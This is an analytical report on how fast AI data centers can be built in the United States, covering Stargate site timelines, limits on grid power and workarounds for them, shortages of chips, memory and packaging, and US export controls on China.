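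The Abilene site has grown quickly since. Epoch AI dates the start of the third and fourth buildings to late May, but *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, listed them as still offline in June. On September 10 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six buildings with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists all eight as running from November 1, with 824 MW of IT power and about 1.2 GW of total power.

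That last step is an extrapolation. Epoch assumed that the eighth building would take as long to finish as the third, and Oracle had given no date for it. New Carlisle's latest increase is also uncertain. Epoch recorded it on October 19, the date it had projected in September, so the entry may reflect the schedule more than a new observation. The firmest figure for Abilene is the 618 MW from September, around 0.9 GW of facility power.

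Nearly halfway through the four years, Stargate had 0.9 to 1.2 GW of its 10 GW in operation. Abilene's estimated cost of $31.2 billion is about 6% of the $500 billion. The project is not necessarily late, because five of the other sites should all finish at the end of 2028. But most of Stargate is still a plan, and a delay of a few months would push much of it past the four-year mark.

Two of OpenAI's forecasts from September 2025 have clearly slipped. OpenAI said that Lordstown was on track to open in 2026, and that Lordstown and Milam together could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, by March 2027. In April 2026, Lordstown had some cleared land but no large data center under construction. Milam had a steel frame and part of a roof in March 2026, and was still not operating in July. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects that the full site will be complete at the end of 2028, based on how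 long other sites have taken rather than on a schedule from the builders.

OpenAI also dropped an expansion at Abilene that would have taken the site to 2.1 GW. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* quotes an OpenAI executive as saying the company "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW, so that capacity will still exist, and the change would appear as a cancellation only in a tally of OpenAI's own sites.

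Shackelford has come further, and Epoch AI expects the site's tenth and last building to be running in November 2028. That estimate takes the completion date in state filings and adds six months for installation and testing. Until November 19, 2026, the site had permission for less than half the power it needs, but that day Texas approved 620 gas engines with 2,582 MW of capacity, as Thomas (2026) reported in Cleanview's newsletter. A state agency blocked a gas pipeline for the New Mexico site in March, but in September Epoch still projected completion in the last quarter of 2028. OpenAI may yet lower its own expectations. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that the company was discussing revised capacity for 2027 after the November elections, in which some candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won.

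### Fast construction and missed dates

In 2026 some industry reports warned that up to half of the data center capacity due that year could be delayed. Yet recent construction has been fast. Epoch's median time from the start of land clearing to 1 GW of facility power is 2 to 2.5 years, and Colossus 2 was much quicker. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, built the first two buildings there in 12 months, excluding land clearing, faster than anything else Cleanview had measured.

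A project can be built quickly and still miss its forecast date. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month each of five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. The results below use Epoch's later estimates of IT power, converted to facility power at the usual ratios.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 |
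| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | About 0.76 GW in late 2026 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | About 0.81 GW in late 2026 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | By November 2026, if the last buildings are running |

Epoch's dates can easily be off by several months, and it considered Atlanta borderline from the start, but all five sites fell behind its forecasts. Prometheus may be the furthest behind. In January 2026, Epoch expected the site to exceed 1,360 MW by late in the year, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Its current total is about 60% of that, if the forecast referred to facility power.

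Delays of a few months can account for alarming totals of late capacity. If developers plan to open data centers at an even rate through 2026 and every one opens six months late, everything due from July onward, half of the year's planned capacity, moves into 2027. A three-month delay would move a quarter of it. With the six-month delay, a project planned for 24 months would take 30, which is still quick for a site that uses as much power as a city.

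Whether the Abilene campus appears late depends as much on when an analyst checks as on the delay itself. Building permits gave March 2026 as the completion date for its third and fourth buildings, which missed it by at least two months, so an analyst checking in June would have recorded a delay. But the whole campus was due in 2026, and if Epoch is right about the last two buildings, an analyst checking in December would have found it finished on time.

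The two kinds of report also cover different projects. Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. A list of everything announced for 2026 would include projects that had barely begun, and the "phantom data centers" that GlobeSt describes, whose developers ask for electricity without firm plans to build. Epoch's median has the opposite bias, because it comes from sites that have already reached 1 GW and leaves out those that stall or never open.

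A general delay of a few months would have a limited effect on a forecast like Aschenbrenner's. The power capacity of the largest site has been doubling every ten months, so if every leading site opened six months late, the largest at any given time would be about a third smaller than planned. His forecast of 10 GW for 2028 is nearly four times the capacity of the largest site now expected, and ordinary construction delays can't explain a gap that wide.

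## Whether electricity can be supplied fast enough

Analysts who expect a physical shortage to slow the build-out often name electricity. A Goldman Sachs banker called power "probably the forever bottleneck" in an October 2026 report described by Mills (2026) in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also treats it as the tightest limit on American computing. Researchers at Epoch AI disagree and think developers will find enough power at a price they can afford. The pessimists mostly count what the public grid can deliver to new customers, while the optimists also count gas engines at the data centers and existing power stations with spare capacity on all but a few days of the year.

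### Why a grid grows slowly

Grids store little electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Planners therefore design for the hour of highest demand, typically on a hot summer afternoon or a cold winter morning, and add a reserve in case power plants fail. The usual American target is at least 15% more generation than peak demand (Carrier Management, 2026). A region with a peak of 100 GW needs at least 115 GW, and a data center that draws 1 GW at the peak adds 1.15 GW to the requirement.

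Much of this equipment sits idle when demand is below its peak. American coal plants and the more efficient gas plants have run at only 50% to 55% of capacity over the past decade, according to S&P Global. They could supply many more data centers on most days, but not on the hottest afternoon of the year. Samantha Dart, a Goldman analyst, expects almost every American grid to be short of spare capacity by 2030.

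Before anything large connects, the grid operator has to check that it won't overload the lines. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the process, which is similar for power plants and for big consumers:

1. The developer applies, and the operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new project attached.
2. If a line or transformer would overload, the operator estimates the cost of an upgrade and the developer decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
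3. The operator designs the physical connection and gives a second quote.
4. The developer signs an agreement, and the utility starts building the upgrades.

For grid connection agreements signed in 2023, the median time from application to signature was 34 months. If one developer withdraws, the grid operator may have to repeat its studies for projects further back in the queue, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. In an extreme case, a wind farm's share of upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it was running.

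The upgrades need transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances and lower it again for use. Manufacturers build the large ones to order. Buyers used to wait two to two and a half years and now wait four or five, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Waits for large gas turbines are also long, commonly over five years, according to Horton's *AI is going to run out of power* (2026).

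Manufacturers could add factories faster, but the last boom made them cautious. Power companies added more than 200 GW of plants to American grids between 2000 and 2005, and then new demand disappeared. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed facilities in 2005 and laid off a tenth of its transformer staff. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, thinks the industry is right to be wary. A transformer factory has to stay busy for decades to repay its cost, so a rush of orders for 2028 is not enough to justify building one.

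Utilities are also out of practice at expanding supply. American electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year for two decades, as Anthropic pointed out in 2025, so utilities had little reason to build.

Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that power supplied to data centers has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown 2% a year. Data centers took only about 5% of American grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth adds about 1% to the load on the whole grid, or half of the usual expansion. But the power needs of AI data centers have been roughly doubling each year. If a load that makes up 3% of the grid doubles within a year, the grid must expand by 3% to supply it, which is more than the usual 2% expansion for all customers.

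### 2,600 gigawatts of proposals

The October Goldman report counts roughly 2,600 GW of proposed American generation and storage projects waiting for a grid connection, more than twice the combined capacity of all existing American power plants. The median project takes about five years from application to operation, up from less than 20 months in 2005.

Developers will never build many of these projects. Applying costs little, and operators handle requests in order of arrival, so it makes sense to apply early and decide later. Some developers have no customer yet, and others submit the same project in several places to see which connection is cheapest. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. If they withdrew the same share of the 2,600 GW now waiting, about 730 GW would remain, which is still more than half of the country's current generating capacity. Investors are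 evidently willing to build power plants, but grid connections are scarce.

Data centers wait in a separate queue, which is an equally unreliable guide to what developers will build. In October 2025, the Texas grid had requests to connect 143.5 GW of data centers, although its record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW.

Grid operators have started to ask developers for larger deposits and proof that they have land, and to study projects in groups so that one withdrawal disrupts the others less. Works in Progress proposes going further by auctioning places at the front of the queue. Texas already connects new power plants before it finishes the grid upgrades, provided developers agree to switch the plants off when lines are full, and it moves projects through the queue faster than any other American grid. In *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI*, RAND expects that faster connections,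 faster permits and better use of existing lines could free a meaningful amount of power by 2030, if officials act quickly.

New plants also contribute less at peak demand than their rated capacity. A solar farm produces nothing on a winter evening, so planners count only part of its capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks about 40,000 American generating units and estimates their dependable capacity in each region. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, put net additions of dependable capacity at barely 15 GW a year, rising above 20 GW by the end of the decade. They expect new data centers to need 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. The grid's spare capacity has covered the difference so far, but they estimate it will run out in 2027.

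They also describe a utility promising a customer 500 MW for 2027, then moving the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage switches any sooner. Utilities often pay no penalty for such delays.

### The case that power won't stop AI

Epoch AI's research collection *AI energy use* includes a December 2025 article by Anson Ho and three colleagues, subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch, explains the reasoning. American power generation hasn't grown for decades, but neither has demand, and prices have stayed roughly flat after inflation. The slow growth may therefore reflect a lack of demand rather than an inability to build.

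The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review guided by more than 100 experts, reaches a similar conclusion. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. They judge that American construction can probably support runs of about 10 GW, so energy is unlikely to stop the growth of training before the end of the decade.

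That conclusion applies to the largest training runs, which need far less power than the whole industry. If trends continue, American AI data centers could draw 100 GW by 2030, mostly for experiments and serving customers. A developer that is short of power can give its biggest training run priority and ration the rest. A shortage might therefore lead first to higher prices and usage limits, without delaying the best models. Bengio and colleagues don't rule out a wider problem, since they list energy among the bottlenecks in a scenario of slower progress that they consider plausible.

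They cite a survey in which the median expert expected AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. That is an average of about 37 GW, which would require 53 GW of data centers running at 70% of capacity. The median forecast is roughly half of what the trend implies.

Most of the warnings concern the years from 2027 to 2030, so the rapid growth of data centers through 2026 doesn't refute them. The Texas grid operator forecasts a power shortage in the summer of 2028. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) describes a model by Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov in which the number of chips limited American AI in 2024 and electricity becomes the limit by 2028.

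### What power costs, and what money can't buy

The optimists' best argument is that electricity is cheap compared with everything else in a data center. Epoch AI put the cost of building and equipping OpenAI's Abilene site, which needs about 1 GW, at $32 billion. Spread over five years, a plausible life for the chips, that is $6.4 billion a year. Running at full power all year, the site would use about 8.8 TWh of electricity.

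- Building and equipment: $32 billion / 5 = $6.4 billion a year
- Electricity: 8.76 million megawatt-hours × $60 = $0.53 billion a year
- Electricity's share of the total: 0.53 / (6.4 + 0.53) = about 8%

Tripling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by 15%. A more detailed model from Epoch AI includes the cost of capital, staff and taxes, and assumes that buildings last longer than chips. Its total is $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power, and its assumptions imply that electricity makes up about 7% of that.

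If chips are already in place but must wait a year for power, the owner loses $6.4 billion of the useful life of the chips and the building, which equals the cost of 12 years of electricity. A company in that position should be willing to pay several times the normal price for power it can have now.

But the calculation assumes that power is for sale, and money can't shorten every wait. Developers can't buy their way to the front of most connection queues, and outbidding another customer for a turbine only changes who waits. Paying more helps most where a substitute exists. For example, developers bought smaller engines when the large turbines sold out, and they can pay for a site in a state with spare capacity. Transformers are harder to replace because almost any large power system needs them.

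### Ways around the grid

The options below differ in how much new electricity they provide. Some only make better use of what already exists.

| Option | Scale | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas | 56 GW announced in the US in 2024 and 2025 | About $3.5 billion for 1 GW, plus fuel | Months for small units, over five years for the largest turbines |
| Solar and batteries | Proven parts, but doubtful for gigawatt sites | $38 to $78 per MWh for solar, before storage | One to three years |
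| Cutting use at peak hours | Up to 76 GW across the US | About $16 million a year in idle equipment for a 1 GW site | Early proposals |
| Restarted reactors | 835 MW at Three Mile Island | About $1.6 billion | Two to four years |
| Training split across sites | 10 GW over a dozen sites, in one design | Extra networking and engineering | Probably after multi-gigawatt sites |
| Data centers in orbit | Nothing near a gigawatt | Depends on launch prices | Exploratory |

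**On-site gas** has done the most so far to supply power quickly. When xAI's first Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that a gas plant able to run a 1 GW site would cost $3.5 billion, adding about 11% to the $32 billion cost.

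Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that getting around the big turbine makers during the turbine shortage "proved far easier than many had feared", because companies such as Wärtsilä, Bergen Engines and Bloom Energy sell smaller engines and fuel cells. In November, Texas approved 620 engines for OpenAI's Shackelford site, averaging about 4 MW each. Their combined capacity exceeds the site's planned 2 GW by more than a quarter, presumably because a site that supplies its own power needs spare engines.

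Forecasts for on-site generation vary widely. SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028, in a market of more than 50 GW a year by 2029. Howden, an insurance broker, calculated that data centers would need about 110 GW of off-grid power by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at 5%, and considered that unlikely. The United States has recently connected about 50 GW a year from all sources, so Howden's doubt seems reasonable. Announcements are well ahead of construction here too. TrendForce counts about 56 GW of planned on-site generation from 2024 and 2025, and notes that most large campuses will still depend on the grid for backup.

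Gas engines also pollute. Nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the Memphis turbines arrived.

Batteries can't run a large data center for long. A common grid battery discharges for about four hours. Running a 1 GW site through a 14-hour winter night would require 14 gigawatt-hours of storage, or 3.5 GW of such batteries, plus enough solar panels to recharge them in a short winter day. Orrerie's *The Power Bill* estimates that solar projects take one to three years and produce power for $38 to $78 per megawatt-hour before storage. Horton thinks solar and batteries could work for 100 MW sites but not for gigawatt sites, because even a private network of that size needs the same scarce transformers. Batteries are more useful for covering a few hours of peak demand. Texas had almost no battery capacity in 2020 and 8.6 GW by October 2025.

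**Cutting use at peak hours** looks like the best bargain. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the existing American grid could serve another 76 GW of data centers if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25% at the right times. That equals 22 hours a year at full power. At $6.4 billion a year for a 1 GW site, 22 idle hours waste about $16 million of equipment time, while a year's delay costs billions. On-site batteries or engines could keep the computers running for some of those hours.

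Ostrovsky remarks that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Training runs draw high power continuously, and a utility has to be sure that the site will cut back when the grid is strained. The 76 GW is a national total, so a developer can't use all of it in Texas, and spare generation doesn't help where the local line is at capacity. Still, the obstacles are mainly software, contracts and rules, which people can change faster than they can build a transmission line. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that data centers run this way could even steady the grid by compensating for changes in wind and solar output.

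**Restarted reactors** supply steady power, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Orrerie puts the cost of the restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania at about $1.6 billion for 835 MW, or about $1.9 billion per gigawatt. That is cheaper than the gas plant, and there is no gas to buy. Meta signed agreements in January 2026 for up to 6.6 GW of nuclear power by 2035, but part of that comes from reactors that already run, and buying their output adds no electricity to the grid.

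**Splitting a training run** across several sites lets a developer look for less power at each one. An October 2025 Epoch AI report by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov described a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, each using about 830 MW. They thought developers would probably build multi-gigawatt sites first. Serving users is easier to spread out, because a model takes seconds to write a long answer and a signal crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second.

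A data center in **orbit** would not need the grid, and Google is exploring a solar-powered one. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so at 25% efficiency, 1 GW would take about three square kilometers of panels. The satellite would also need roughly a square kilometer of radiators at room temperature, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. The operator would have to launch the panels and radiators along with the computers. In return, it would avoid the wait for a grid connection and save the money spent on electricity, which is 8% of a data center's cost on the figures above.

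### China's surplus

Chinese developers have little need for workarounds. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI centers in 2025 and reported that people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). An analyst cited by Delaware Valley Journal says China connected 429 GW of new capacity in 2024, and Fincom's *Power Divide* gives a figure of 543 GW for 2025.

Wind and solar made up 83% of the capacity China added in 2024, so a direct comparison with American additions somewhat overstates China's advantage. But if those wind and solar farms produce a fifth of their capacity on average, they still supply about 71 GW, more than twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025 (about 30 GW). China also added 54 GW of coal and gas plants that year, which can run when demand peaks. SemiAnalysis estimates that the United States adds barely 15 GW of dependable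 capacity a year from all sources.

Goldman expects China to have about 400 GW of effective spare capacity by 2030, more than three times what all the world's data centers are expected to need then, according to Briefly's *AI's biggest expansion challenge isn't chips, say Goldman analysts*. Most of China's users live in the east, but its cheapest energy is in the west, so a national plan launched in 2022 moves computing westward, according to the Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America’s hidden arms race with China*.

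Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) treats a country's AI output as limited by power or chips, whichever is scarcer. It concludes that America is short of power, while China is short of chips, largely because of export controls. China's spare electricity lets it run less efficient chips that an American developer might not want to spend scarce power on. China also has an advantage as the world's largest producer of the transformers and switches that American data centers are waiting for.

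### The 1999 forecast and the risk of overbuilding

In the United States, customers or shareholders would have to pay for a large surplus of power plants. Data centers used 1.9% of the nation's electricity in 2018, although the American coal industry had claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half of it by 2020 and that the country should build many more coal plants.

The forecast started from an industry estimate of the internet's electricity use, which researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory examined that same year and found to be about eight times too high. The forecast also assumed that the number of machines would keep growing rapidly, without allowing enough for improvements in their efficiency. Laptops and flat screens replaced equipment that used much more electricity, and chips did far more work per watt. American electricity use was almost flat from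 2005 to 2023, while internet traffic grew enormously.

Amory Lovins, a physicist known for his work on energy efficiency, thinks the country may be repeating the mistake. Lovins (2025) calls AI's future electricity needs "wildly uncertain" and warns of a "12-figure overbuild", meaning at least $100 billion spent on data centers and power supply that nobody will need. He says AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year. If so, AI's electricity use would fall unless people used about four times as much AI each year.

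Epoch AI finds that demand for computation has so far outpaced gains in efficiency. Ostrovsky explains that developers have used the savings to build larger models, which attracted more customers. Estimates of current demand are also more reliable than in 1999, because analysts can check them against permits and satellite images. Neither fact guarantees that the growth will continue, and forecasts made within months of each other disagreed. In July 2025 Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028, while in November 2025 Epoch AI expected 20 to 30 GW by late 2027.

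Lovins is more persuasive about who should carry the risk. Chips last perhaps five years, while a gas plant or transmission line lasts for decades. If an AI company fails in its fifth year, the utility's other customers may have to keep paying for the plant or line for decades. Lovins wants markets to put that risk on the people who stand to gain. Utilities increasingly do this by demanding deposits, bank guarantees, or contracts that oblige a data center to pay for power whether or not it uses it. On-site generation puts the risk on the developer and its lenders from the start.

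These protections don't remove the conflict between the risks of shortage and overexpansion. Manufacturers hold back because they remember 2005, and their caution lengthens the shortage. If they all expanded as fast as AI developers want and demand then fell short, the closures would happen again. A surplus of ordinary grid equipment would at least have other uses, since electric cars and factories need power too.

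### Heat

Even with unlimited power plants, heat would limit how much energy people can use on Earth, because nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, but the limit is very far away. Warming the planet by 1°C in the long run would take roughly 1.3 watts of extra heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, or about 660,000 GW in total. That is more than thirty times the energy humanity now uses for everything. Data centers use 1.5% of the world's electricity, an average of about 50 GW.

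If AI's power demand doubled every year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would reach 960 GW at the end of 2030. The heat from that much power use would warm the planet by less than two-thousandths of a degree, and the carbon dioxide from gas-fired power would cause far more warming. Continued doubling would bring demand to 660,000 GW around 2040, but long before then the industry would need more power than the world can generate.

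Heat does rule out Andreessen's thousandfold increase in energy use, at least on Earth. If eight billion people each started from 5 kilowatts, a modest figure for a rich country, a thousandfold increase would bring their total use to 40 million GW, equal to a third of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. At the same rate of 1°C for every 660,000 GW, releasing that much heat would warm the planet by around 60°C. Solar power would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but at today's efficiency the panels would have to cover more than the Earth's entire surface.

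## Whether chips and memory can be supplied fast enough

Electricity was the most common obstacle for AI developers in 2024 and 2025, but by early 2026 many were short of chips instead. Altman said in February 2026 that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, collects more than a dozen similar statements by executives.

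### Making an AI chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but other companies manufacture them. TSMC makes the logic dies, the parts that do the calculations, on silicon wafers. It uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, to print circuits smaller than a virus (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*).

Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They build it by stacking chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. TSMC then sets the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. This packaging process is called CoWoS.

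Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that the four American AI chip designers used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and computers. But they took 80% to 85% of TSMC's packaging capacity, and nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025. Other buyers had little of either left to bid for, so the designers had to wait for new production lines.

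Spare capacity for making logic chips is shrinking too. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which has run near or above its planned capacity since late 2025, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year and total capacity stayed the same, AI's share of that capacity would rise from 11% to 88% in three years.

Logic and memory factories take years to build because they need clean rooms with purer air than an operating theater, since a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. Packaging capacity has been somewhat easier to expand, but TSMC still needed about two years to relieve a shortage that began in 2023.

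A gigabyte of HBM also takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so making more HBM leaves fewer wafers for other memory. Each generation of AI chips needs more HBM than the last. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

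### Why chipmakers build less than customers ask for

Memory makers have good reason to fear a slump. More than 20 sizable companies made memory in the 1990s, and repeated booms and busts have reduced them to three main ones. The latest bust followed the pandemic, when customers worried about shortages ordered the same chips twice. Manufacturers expanded to meet the inflated orders and were left with idle factories. TSMC and the big memory companies then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as ChatGPT was setting off the AI boom.

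A simple example shows why caution makes sense for them. Suppose each unit of new capacity earns a chipmaker $1 if customers use it and loses $2 if they don't. The unit is worth building only if the chance that customers will use it is better than two in three, so the chipmaker will build less than its own best guess about demand, and much less than its customers ask for. If customers agreed to cover $1.50 of the loss, any chance better than one in three would be enough, and the chipmaker would build more than its best guess.

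Several customers are now reportedly offering to take on that risk by paying for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the EUV machines. Memory makers are also signing more long-term supply agreements, according to *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026).

TSMC has remained careful. It reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and it reserves some for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple. Wei said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. TSMC also loses less by underbuilding than most companies would, because customers who can't get enough chips from it have almost no other supplier.

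### Growth in chips and in the capacity to run agents

Supply has grown quickly despite these shortages. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as Nvidia's H100 reached the market and developers rushed to compete with ChatGPT. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin chips are counted.

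Better chips account for part of the growth. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that rate still holds, the number of chips must also be growing about 1.6-fold a year to give 2.5-fold growth in total. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and because the newer ones are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled.

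According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of all chips sold to date to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold. The figures differ because computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, which count only peak calculating speed, but a chip running a model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

To write each word, the chips have to read the model, or at least the parts they need, from memory. If those parts take up 500 gigabytes and the chips can together read 20,000 gigabytes a second, they can read them 40 times a second. This limits each user to roughly 40 words a second, however fast the processors calculate. Each reading can serve many users at once, but the chips must also store and read a separate record of each user's session. An agent that works for hours builds up a very long record, so the chips may run out of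 memory long before they reach the limit of their calculating speed.

Newer chips have more memory, read it faster and exchange data more quickly with neighboring chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the average unit of computing power could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier (4.6 / 2.6). Epoch expects this growth to slow.

Demand for compute could still grow faster than supply. Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of compute for long agent tasks would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users toward smaller ones. Those users might not lose much, because small models improve quickly enough to match recent large ones.

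### Memory and packaging in late 2026

Memory makers sold more than $192 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, 24.5% more than in the second, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Most of the growth came from higher prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that revenue had risen 369% in a year, while shipments had risen only about 4%. Revenue per unit was therefore about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier (4.69 / 1.04), although part of that increase reflects a shift toward more expensive types of memory.

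Memory prices are now rising more slowly. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to increase 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, and its quarterly forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further 8% to 31%. Memory would still be extremely expensive, but the fastest price increases would be over.

Buyers may still be unable to get enough memory even when prices rise more slowly. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said that supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. Total production is unlikely to fall that far while memory is so profitable. The sources probably meant deliveries to smaller buyers, since large customers have reserved so much of the output.

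In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicted that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It forecast that memory, including flash storage, would make up 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The table shows what these forecasts would mean if total spending in 2025 were 100.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital expenditure | 198 | 297 |
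| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Spending on everything else, including buildings, power equipment and processors, would fall by 9% in a year when total spending rose by half. The 68% looks too high, because memory was only 63% of the cost of AI chip components in late 2025, and those components are only part of what a data center costs. But even a smaller shift toward memory would mean that capital expenditure is growing faster than the build-out itself.

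Other buyers of memory are suffering more. CNAS cites forecasts that the shortage will shrink the personal computer market by 11% in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13%. Meta plans to use some older data center equipment for longer because it can't get new servers fast enough.

Packaging supply seemed to be improving in the spring of 2026, when CNAS repeated SemiAnalysis's assessment that it was "tight but easing". But by July, Wei was telling investors that packaging limited his customers' growth. A packaging shortage had also led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, a rate of 3.2 million a year, which is closer to the lower forecast.

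Industry leaders disagree about how long the shortages will last. Wei said in April 2026 that TSMC's supply would catch up with demand in 2027, but TSMC has already sold the capacity for its next-generation 2-nanometer process through 2028. SK Hynix's chief executive thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030.

### Chips or power, year by year

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that chips would constrain AI less than power would. That was reasonable at the time, because AI used only a small share of advanced wafers. The table shows which constraint seems to have been tightest in each year.

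| Year | Tightest constraint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chips, because of packaging | CNAS identifies packaging as the binding constraint on chip production |
| 2024 | Probably power | CNAS calls power the most common constraint, though packaging was very tight by the end of the year |
| 2025 | Power for many companies, with memory close behind | Microsoft still named energy as its main concern late in the year, while four chip designers were buying nearly all HBM |
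| 2026 | Chips, because of memory, wafers and packaging | OpenAI and TSMC both named chips, DRAM prices soared, and renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier |

Aschenbrenner was therefore probably right about 2024 and 2025 but wrong about 2026. The evidence for 2024 is mixed, because in the model by Litowitz and colleagues, chips limit American AI that year. The evidence for 2026 is stronger because it includes prices as well as executives' statements. Old chips normally get cheaper as better ones appear, so a rise in the price of renting a 2022 chip is a clear sign of scarcity.

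Chips can be in short supply even if Aschenbrenner's other forecasts come true. The largest site passed a million H100-equivalents in 2026, as he predicted, but developers wanted even more chips than he had expected them to get.

The two constraints also affect each other. A company that expects a power shortage orders fewer chips. Chipmakers then have less reason to expand, so there may not be enough chips when the power becomes available. Power could become the tighter limit again in 2027 or 2028, especially if SemiAnalysis is right that the American grid's spare capacity is about to run out.

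### Export controls

US export controls are the main limit on Chinese developers' supply of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times. It also restricts the chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that China would need to make its own AI chips. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new controls closed off that market.

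Smugglers are getting chips into China despite the export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China still has only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, including chips it made itself, compared with 72% for the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

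Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the *Business Times*. This is the worst case, since officials can still grant licenses.

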